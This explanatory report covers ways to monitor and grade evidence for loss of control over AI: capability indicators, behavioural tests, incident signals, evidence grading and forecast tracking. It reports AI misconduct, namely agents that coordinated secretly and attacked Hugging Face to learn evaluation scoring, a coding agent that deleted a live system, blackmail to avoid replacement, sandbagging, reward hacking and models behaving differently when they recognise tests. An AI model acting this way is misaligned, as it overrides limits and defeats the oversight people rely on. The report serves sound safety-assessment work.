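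One candidate was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can find, update and reuse in new situations. In the draft diagram, five other abilities depended on it:

- reinterpreting old data in the light of new information
- learning from data that keeps changing
- continuing to learn over time
- coping with long delays between an action and its result
- reasoning by analogy

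Cremer and Whittlestone called their method a prototype and wanted more experts to check its diagram. They hoped that early warnings would give the public time to debate a technology before companies deployed it.

The list of milestones also included reading comprehension, answering questions about images, and mathematical reasoning. Since 2021, developers have made great advances in all three, largely by enlarging and further training the same general kind of model. If many abilities improve together, no single one gives much early warning. Experts also need to agree on how to test for a canary. Today's agents can keep notes and search them later, but experts could disagree about whether that is flexible memory.

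*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build permanent teams to measure AI instead of calling in experts whenever something happened. Clark worked at Anthropic. The paper distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to reveal changes. In one example of measurement, the American standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems in 2019 and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce such results continuously.

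They also suggested comparing trends. A government might find that AI for attacking computer systems is improving faster than AI for defending them, and put money into defence. Someone watching for loss of control could similarly compare the length of the tasks agents complete with the share of their misbehaviour that monitoring catches, since a gap between the two would be more informative than either trend alone.

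Much of what people have built since then resembles this plan more than a map of canaries. The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States test models for their governments. Nonprofits such as METR and Epoch AI publish many of the figures that officials rely on. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for deception and other worrying behaviour by AI systems in conversations that users have posted online.

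The proposals have become more intrusive. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark said governments should use only the information available to an ordinary customer, which excludes models that companies use only internally. By August 2026, *The Closing Window* was calling for companies to report their systems' capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and for laws to protect whistleblowers. Otherwise, it warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

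### What the main indicators measure

The most widely quoted indicator is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures it mostly with software tasks. In November, METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

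A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, so a team that met every six months would find the figure more than three times as high each time. If the trend continued, public models would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, around the end of August 2027. In their scenario of continued progress, Hobbs and colleagues had AI doing month-long tasks by 2030. But they meant many kinds of professional work, whereas METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers evaluators can check.

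The 27 hours is a measure of a task's difficulty, based on the time a person needs to do it. People often take it to mean that a model can work unattended for that long, but a model might finish in much less time. The model is also unreliable at tasks this difficult, succeeding only half the time. If a project required three such tasks in a row, and the model's successes were independent, it would complete the project one time in eight.

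Measuring the horizon also takes more work as it gets longer. To find out whether a model has a 100-hour horizon, evaluators need tasks of about that length and people to do them. If two people each did fifty such tasks, the work would take 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work for one person. At the current pace, the horizon would double more than 16 times in five years, so evaluators would have to hire many people at once or find another method.

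Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, combines results from many standard tests into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equals about four months of progress at that pace.

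The index lets researchers compare models that were given different tests, and keep tracking progress when an old test stops being useful. But nobody can tell from a score of 190 what a system could do to a power grid. People worried about loss of control want to know about particular abilities, such as hacking, deceiving people and running without supervision, any of which could improve suddenly while the index hardly moved.

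Benchmark saturation affects both indicators. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can't distinguish them from still better ones. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) includes a typical case, OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer. Accuracy rose from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, when the human baseline was about 72%. Scores on a saturated benchmark level off, which readers may mistake for a slowdown in AI. Readers may also overestimate progress if test questions have leaked into a model's training data, because the leak raises its score without improving its ability. Sarma and colleagues suggest adding new questions every month and keeping some tests secret.

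### Tests of behaviour, and models that recognise them

Indicators of capability show what a system could do, but not whether it would do it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They divided loss of control into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring, and used 29 tasks to measure 13 aspects of these. The motives included self-preservation and power-seeking, and the forms of evasion included deception and "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do. They multiplied the results for motive, capability and evasion to get an overall score, so a system that was very low on any of the three would also score low overall.

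To check the score, they put 13 models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure whenever a model reached a harmful goal without the monitor noticing. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Capability alone did not explain the results, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, a model of similar ability.

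With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 could reflect a true value anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.95. Five of the models also belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen, so they aren't fully independent. When Huang and colleagues compared models within particular scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. More importantly, the score predicts failures in simulations that the same researchers designed, and nobody knows how well it would predict failures outside them.

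All such indicators are harder to interpret when models can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks it is in real use and never when it notices a test. If it notices 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If the next version is just as dangerous in real use but notices 95% of tests, they will measure 0.5%, an apparent fourfold improvement. Evaluators therefore need to report how often a model recognises tests as well as how often it misbehaves, and they need evidence from outside the laboratory.

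### Looking for signs in real use

The AI Index counted a record 362 reported incidents in 2025. An increase could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested. If incidents double while use triples, the risk per use falls by a third. The count also gives the same weight to very different events, so an embarrassing chatbot error and an escape from a test environment might each add one. It leaves out incidents that companies keep quiet.

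In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and the investigation of weapons programmes, and listed 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They rated each trace for how easily outsiders could look for it and how much it would reveal.

Two signs did well on both counts. One was a conversation in which a user reports that an AI system has manipulated them or refused to comply. The Loss of Control Observatory has documented hundreds of these incidents, though people are more likely to post a strange conversation than a dull one, and some may invent them. The other was a mismatch between effort and purpose, such as an agent that does far more than its task requires or uses the methods of a national intelligence agency for something trivial. Activity that continues day and night without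 human pauses was less useful because it's easy to imitate.

The experts had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models, since an escaped agent might still need to call those models. Outsiders mostly can't see this traffic, and it would reveal less if capable agents could run entirely on local machines. Bollinger and colleagues would have an independent international body combine such evidence. They also acknowledge that the 12 traces can't yet be tested against a real loss of control, because nobody has confirmed one.

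The most unusual suggestion is to monitor the people who operate AI agents. As agents prove useful, operators check the agents' work less carefully and let them make decisions that nobody meant to hand over. This could be an early sign of passive loss of control. A hospital could measure how carefully staff check an AI system's recommendations by occasionally inserting a deliberate error, in a safe exercise, and recording how often they notice.

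### A weak signal or noise?

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR (2026) examined their conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

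An assessor who recorded only that "AI agents attacked a company" would lose most of this information. The agents' coordination is evidence for any scenario in which isolation fails and many systems act together. They apparently attacked the company to get a better score, which is a serious problem but gives less support to a scenario in which AI systems seek lasting power over people. The investigation also suggested a new warning sign, unsanctioned communication between agents. Tracking time horizons and index scores would not have revealed the message board.

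Before the attack, a single message from one agent to another would have been a weak signal at most. A weak signal is an early, ambiguous observation that is more likely if a scenario is developing than if it isn't, while noise is equally likely either way. A strange observation can still be noise, because so many people use AI that rare oddities occur every day.

Suppose a scenario has a 1% chance of being under way, and someone makes an observation that is three times as likely if the scenario is under way as if it is not. The probability rises to about 3%. Three independent observations of the same strength would raise it to about 21%. Three newspaper articles about one incident would leave it at about 3%, because they all report the same observation. Scanners who count each article as a separate observation will become alarmed much too quickly.

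In practice nobody knows that the ratio is exactly three, but scanners can still write down the competing explanations and what they would expect to see next under each. In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. If the problem was that someone had given the agent too much access, such accidents should become rarer as companies tighten permissions. If agents are increasingly ignoring limits that get in the way of a task, they should start working around the tighter permissions too. A single outage fits both explanations, but a year of similar reports might fit only one.

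### When scanning becomes a ritual

A team can keep scanning for years after the work has stopped being useful. One sign is a list that hardly changes, or that consists of things everyone already knows. A team can easily check how well known the items are by asking participants whether they have heard of each one, as the conservation scanners do. Another sign is that discussion never changes the scores, since the team could then have collected the same scores with a form. A team that still reports a benchmark two years after it saturated has probably stopped asking why it chose that benchmark.

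Scanners should also be able to name issues they got wrong. If every item on an old list has "developed", as superintelligence did in the conservation review, the scanners have probably stretched their definitions to fit events. Removing an issue is as informative as adding one if the scanners publish their reason.

The most serious failure is the one Whittlestone and Clark feared, a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government". They recommended starting with small projects for officials who already need an answer. A team watching for loss of control might start by asking whoever decides next year's incident response budget what observation would make them want to increase it. After a year or two, the team can ask the same officials what they have done differently because of the scan.

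## Grading the evidence for a scenario

A team that watches for loss of control over AI collects studies of uneven quality. Some test a dozen models under careful controls, while others describe one strange conversation. To tell whether the evidence has become stronger since last year, the team has to grade studies by the same rules each year.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (October 2026) published and applied a set of such rules in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They used earlier writing about how AI might escape human control to identify eight properties that a system would need to do so. They then chose 19 experimental studies of those properties. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs to grade.

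### From scores to a verdict

Three of the authors scored every pair on three kinds of validity. One is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that people who evaluate AI have paid limited attention to it. For example, researchers studying sandbagging instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object that this may show only that models follow instructions.

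Content validity is whether a test covers the whole property it is meant to measure. A persuasion test made up of short debates leaves out persuasion by an AI system that wins someone's trust over months. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment, with other models and in ordinary use.

The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. Fixed rules then turned the three scores into a grade for the study:

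- A single "insufficient" makes the study speculative.
- If at least two scores are "reasonable" and none is "insufficient", the study makes the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on what it found.
- Any other combination makes the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

A property gets a "highly" grade only if no study of at least weak standing points in the opposite direction. It gets a "weakly" grade if most of the evidence points in one direction. It is speculative if all its studies are speculative or if roughly equal numbers point in each direction.

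| Property | What the AI system does | Studies for / against | Grade | Range under stricter and more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plans and pursues goals by itself | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Makes and maintains copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues an unintended goal that happened to work in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
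| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how people score it | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Uses knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
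| Strategic deception | Misleads people in order to achieve something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. No study scored "reasonable" on external validity. Only one received a "highly" grade, and it found that the models it tested lacked situational awareness.

### One study, from experiment to grade

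The only evidence for goal misgeneralisation came from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. On a set of selected questions about other subjects, the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

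The study had good controls, which showed that training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect the model was picking up the assistant's apparent intent, and they call the result emergent misalignment.

Uuk and colleagues scored the first version of the study, from 2025. One rater chose "reasonable" for construct validity and the other two chose "caution". All three chose "caution" for content and external validity. These ratings made the study weakly plausible, and the property got the same grade because there was no other study.

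Betley and colleagues write that emergent misalignment differs from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and not directed at a goal. Bengio and colleagues give a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, which showed that it had learned a definite but wrong goal.

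Under Uuk and colleagues' rules, a test should score "insufficient" if it appears to measure something substantially different from the property in question. They raised this doubt about goal misgeneralisation in their discussion but did not change the grade. If two raters had scored the evidence "insufficient" for this reason, goal misgeneralisation would have been classed as speculative.

The experiment itself has held up well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* introduces training data that produces emergent misalignment more consistently, and reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the effect. A future review should probably give emergent misalignment its own row in the table.

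### Grades, probabilities and confidence

"Weakly plausible" describes the strength and direction of the evidence, and doesn't imply that loss of control has a low probability, or any other probability. A lottery player has excellent evidence that the chance of winning is tiny, while a rumour of a job offer is poor evidence for something that may well be true. Two people who put the probability of loss of control at 1% and 50% could both accept Uuk and colleagues' grades.

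The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has long kept likelihood separate from confidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out its rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, so "likely" means at least 66% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the evidence, its consistency and how far experts agree. Under the guidance, authors should not read confidence as a probability, or write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. If scientists understand a process poorly, authors should describe the evidence and agreement without assigning a confidence level.

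Much of the research on loss of control is in that last position. Reporting evidence and agreement separately would also fix a weakness in Uuk and colleagues' labels, where "speculative" can mean either that the studies are badly flawed or that usable studies contradict each other. Autonomous replication is speculative for the second reason. In IPCC terms it would have limited evidence and low agreement, so a ministry would know to find out why the two studies conflict.

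In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence in ordinary phrases that are easy to read but hard to compare across editions, such as "early signs" of relevant capabilities and "growing experimental evidence" of deception. If next year's edition refers to "clear signs", readers won't know whether the evidence improved or a different writer chose the phrase. The chapter does list what has changed since the previous edition and where evidence is missing, which a later reviewer can check.

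### How much the grades depend on the method

Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence on debates about AI safety, and left out research that didn't discuss its connection to loss of control. Striking results attract more attention than null results, so the selection probably favours evidence that the properties exist. They reply, fairly, that even this favourable selection produced only weak grades. But some of those grades might have been speculative or negative if the missing null results had been included.

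The 25 pairs also contain less independent evidence than they seem to, because one experiment can count towards several grades. In an experiment by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, models that faced replacement could blackmail an employee whose affair they had discovered in an email. This experiment counts towards the grades for agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the invented situation put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal. If their objection is right, it weakens all three grades.

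All three raters agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, two of the three agreed on 29, and all three differed on one. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.24. It is low partly because almost four fifths of all ratings were "caution", which makes agreement by chance very common. A measure less sensitive to this was 0.67. But a scale on which nearly everything gets the middle score will rarely show a change from one year to the next.

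Some important grades were also very close. The "highly implausible" result on situational awareness, from a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, needed two "reasonable" scores and got each by two votes to one. If one rater had changed one of those votes to "caution", no study in the assessment would have earned a "highly" grade. Situational awareness is also the only property whose grade reverses direction under more generous scoring. Stricter scoring makes the grade stronger, presumably because it disqualifies studies with opposing results, but a rater that strict might well have marked down Phuong and colleagues' study too.

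Grading the properties one at a time does not firmly support the overall verdict of "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues call the properties "necessary contributors" to loss of control. If every one were strictly necessary, the scenario could be no more plausible than its least plausible property, and situational awareness is graded weakly implausible. Some properties are probably alternatives, since reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation can lead to the same kind of failure. Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the grades because nobody has a validated model of how the properties interact. That is a good reason to publish all eight grades and to give the overall verdict little weight.

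All three raters list the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, among their affiliations. The grades are modest, so this affiliation didn't obviously tilt them. Still, people who work together tend to share assumptions about what counts as deception or agency. The raters could also see lists of validity problems that AI models had drawn up, so their judgements weren't fully independent. A panel that included someone like Summerfield, who doubts much of this research, would make the next set of grades more convincing.

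### What a repeat on 2026 models would need

Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025 and assessed models available up to the middle of that year. By the time they published, the time horizons METR measured were many times longer. But if only METR's studies were updated, the grade for agency would probably stay the same, because grades are based on the quality of a test and not on how well the models did on it. A repeat of the assessment therefore has to record the level of each ability next to the grade.

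Reassessment should start with the negative findings, which go out of date fastest. A 2025 model's failure to copy itself to another server is weak evidence about its successors. Researchers could rerun the replication tests and Phuong and colleagues' tests on current models without designing new ones, and a changed result would alter the direction of a grade.

One existing candidate for measuring situational awareness is *EvalDetectBench*, in which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

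This looks like strong evidence against the grade of "weakly implausible", but under the existing rules the grade might not change. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues used the same basic method, and all three raters judged its construct validity "insufficient". A model may recognise a test because it saw the questions in training. Summerfield and colleagues add that sorting other people's transcripts doesn't show that a model knows anything about its own situation.

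That distinction matters much less to someone who relies on safety tests, because a model that recognises a test from memory can still behave differently in it. The next review could grade the ability to recognise tests separately from self-knowledge. Li and colleagues' results would be strong evidence for the first, but they don't show how often models assess, unprompted, whether they are being tested, or whether this changes their behaviour.

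Uuk and colleagues' main uncertainty about reward hacking was whether models would exploit scoring systems without an experimenter arranging it. Then, in the summer's incidents, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scored. But the grading rules treat evidence from a single model in a single situation as a reason to rate external validity "insufficient", so one of the most realistic pieces of evidence so far could be graded speculative. Incidents need their own rules covering how complete the logs are and who investigated.

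New raters should also rescore some of the original 19 studies without seeing the earlier scores, so that the new grades can be compared with the old ones. If the new raters are consistently harsher, part of any change in grades comes from them. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts rely too heavily on previous estimates, and suggest that everyone write down a judgement before the group talks. Test scores also need to be comparable. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in their scores on real-use transcripts depended on which model had written the transcript, enough to change how the models ranked. A team that switched transcripts between years could mistake the resulting change in scores for progress.

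### Behaviour that nobody can safely test

No responsible researcher would run a fully realistic test of autonomous replication, which would involve releasing a model onto the internet to steal its own weights, rent servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Uuk and colleagues conclude that high external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties, however much evaluators improve. Researchers can test the steps separately or build an imitation of the internet, but a model may recognise the imitation.

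If a model doesn't show a dangerous ability in a limited test, that is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can replicate in the real world, and that a safe test would reveal the ability in 20% of the models that have it and never in the others. If the model fails the test, the probability that it can replicate falls to about 44%. If the test would reveal the ability in 90% of the models that have it, the probability would fall to about 9%. Reviewers should therefore report how likely a test was to find the behaviour, as well as whether it did.

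When experiments provide this little evidence, the assessment has to rely partly on theory. Summerfield and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept several arguments that AI systems could come to scheme. Training with a badly specified reward often produces unintended behaviour. Models learn from text full of human deceit, and they already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody gave them. Researchers have observed all of these, but nobody has observed a system going further and pursuing lasting power over people. The arguments therefore give more reason to look for that behaviour than to believe in it.

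Theory also helps to interpret experiments. Summerfield and colleagues imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered, yet some experiments on resisting shutdown also give a model two conflicting instructions, with a more menacing story. Some scientists go further and hold that behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if some theoretical feature justifies the inference. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines this rule. It is a sensible precaution against treating AI systems as people, but it is too strict for safety work, because an agent that disables its monitoring can do damage whether or not it understands what it is doing.

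Reviewers can use the IPCC guidance to record theory and experiment together. When one finding depends on another, they grade each separately, and they may be very sure of an effect while doubting its cause. A reviewer could have high confidence that people would struggle to shut down a capable system that had copied itself to thousands of servers, but assign no confidence level to whether any system will be able and inclined to copy itself that way. The reviewer could then revise the second judgement after next year's experiments without revisiting the first.

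## Estimating probabilities and keeping score

A minister deciding how much to spend on preparing for loss of control of AI needs a probability as well as a grade for the strength of the evidence. Nobody can calculate that probability from past cases, so assessors rely on people's estimates. They have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, run forecasting tournaments and built models of AI progress. Enough of these forecasts can now be checked against what happened to show how far to trust them.

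### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known series of surveys began in 2016 with 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. That first survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Almost four in five of those invited didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

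*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, of whom 1,714 answered this question. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date had moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060.

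ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. But the researchers' expectations for specific tasks changed little. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their view of what it would do next.

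The dates haven't always moved earlier. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found a median date of around 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Several surveys after that predicted later dates, before the 2023 survey returned to roughly the same range.

The wording of a question affects forecasts as much as the passage of time does. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents in which year the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the probability by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The two groups' answers differed by 17 years.

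| What people were asked to date | Who answered | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task, with probabilities fixed and years to fill in | AI researchers, 2023 | About 2040 |
| The same, with years fixed and probabilities to fill in | AI researchers, 2023 | About 2057 |
| Machines better at every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Sarma and colleagues attribute the late date for occupations partly to the time it takes to deploy AI in the economy. However, respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Some may have considered adoption anyway, or thought more about physical work when they read "occupation". Respondents had also just considered surgeons, truck drivers and other specific jobs, which may have reminded them how much those jobs involve. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right.

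Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves also requires judgement. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 survey's date as 2061, while *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives it as 2058, so a reviewer should reanalyse old answers with the current method before announcing that opinion has shifted by a few years.

Answers about catastrophe vary at least as much. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the median researcher in a 2019 survey gave a 2% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction. In a 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad.

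Interviews can bring out reasons that surveys miss, as well as disagreements that are lost when a survey reports only a median. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see unreleased systems but also have a stake in those systems' success.

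### A panel that answers repeatedly

If different people answer each survey, the results may change even if nobody's opinion has. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem with a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month. It launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and wrote explanations of their answers.

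*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports results from the Forecasting Research Institute's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expected date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

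The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it does not mean an even chance of AGI by 2050. For someone who gave both median answers, the chance by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% some years later.

People answering the question are also predicting the panel's verdict, which might lag behind the technology. Such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its launch report after readers found an error in how it had presented one of them, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

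In 2025 and again in 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rating rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the expected increase had already happened.

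### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months they forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to encourage both accurate predictions and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

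When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those concerned AI's performance on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across these four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

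The same people were too hopeful about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

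Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. A reviewing team should therefore publish a simple trend forecast next to its experts' forecasts, so that readers can see whether the experts are more accurate.

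Some of the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Todd reports that a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of experts on the institute's panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

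Todd also graded the forecasts he had made as a member of the panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for the error. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he had assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, but on the curve that such scores tend to follow, it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

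Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now. This fits the distinction Sarma and colleagues make between a capability and its effects, and it means that a good record of forecasting one is little evidence of skill at forecasting the other.

### Grading and revising "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, and its predictions are publicly scored in detail against real events. The method is to write a dated sequence of events, wait, measure how fast real events are following it, and stretch or shorten the remaining timeline to match. If the scenario puts an event 20 months ahead and the world moves at 75% of the scenario's pace, the event should happen in about 27 months.

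*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* had predicted that AI would score 85% on a well-known programming benchmark by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

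By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the increase may come from their decision to stop counting older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also acknowledged several misses. The Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story, AI companies' security was worse than predicted, and a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had barely changed. All three errors concern how people respond to AI, which their models of computing power and coding speed don't cover.

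An outside reader who checked 53 predictions in April reached a similar verdict. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rates 27 of them as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track and only four as behind. The other 22 were just emerging or not yet testable. The success rate is 51% of all the predictions, or 87% of those with a clear result.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025. But in April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

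In August, Kokotajlo estimated the date in three ways, from time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The results agreed closely, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and he and his co-authors admitted that they might unconsciously have picked numbers that confirmed their views.

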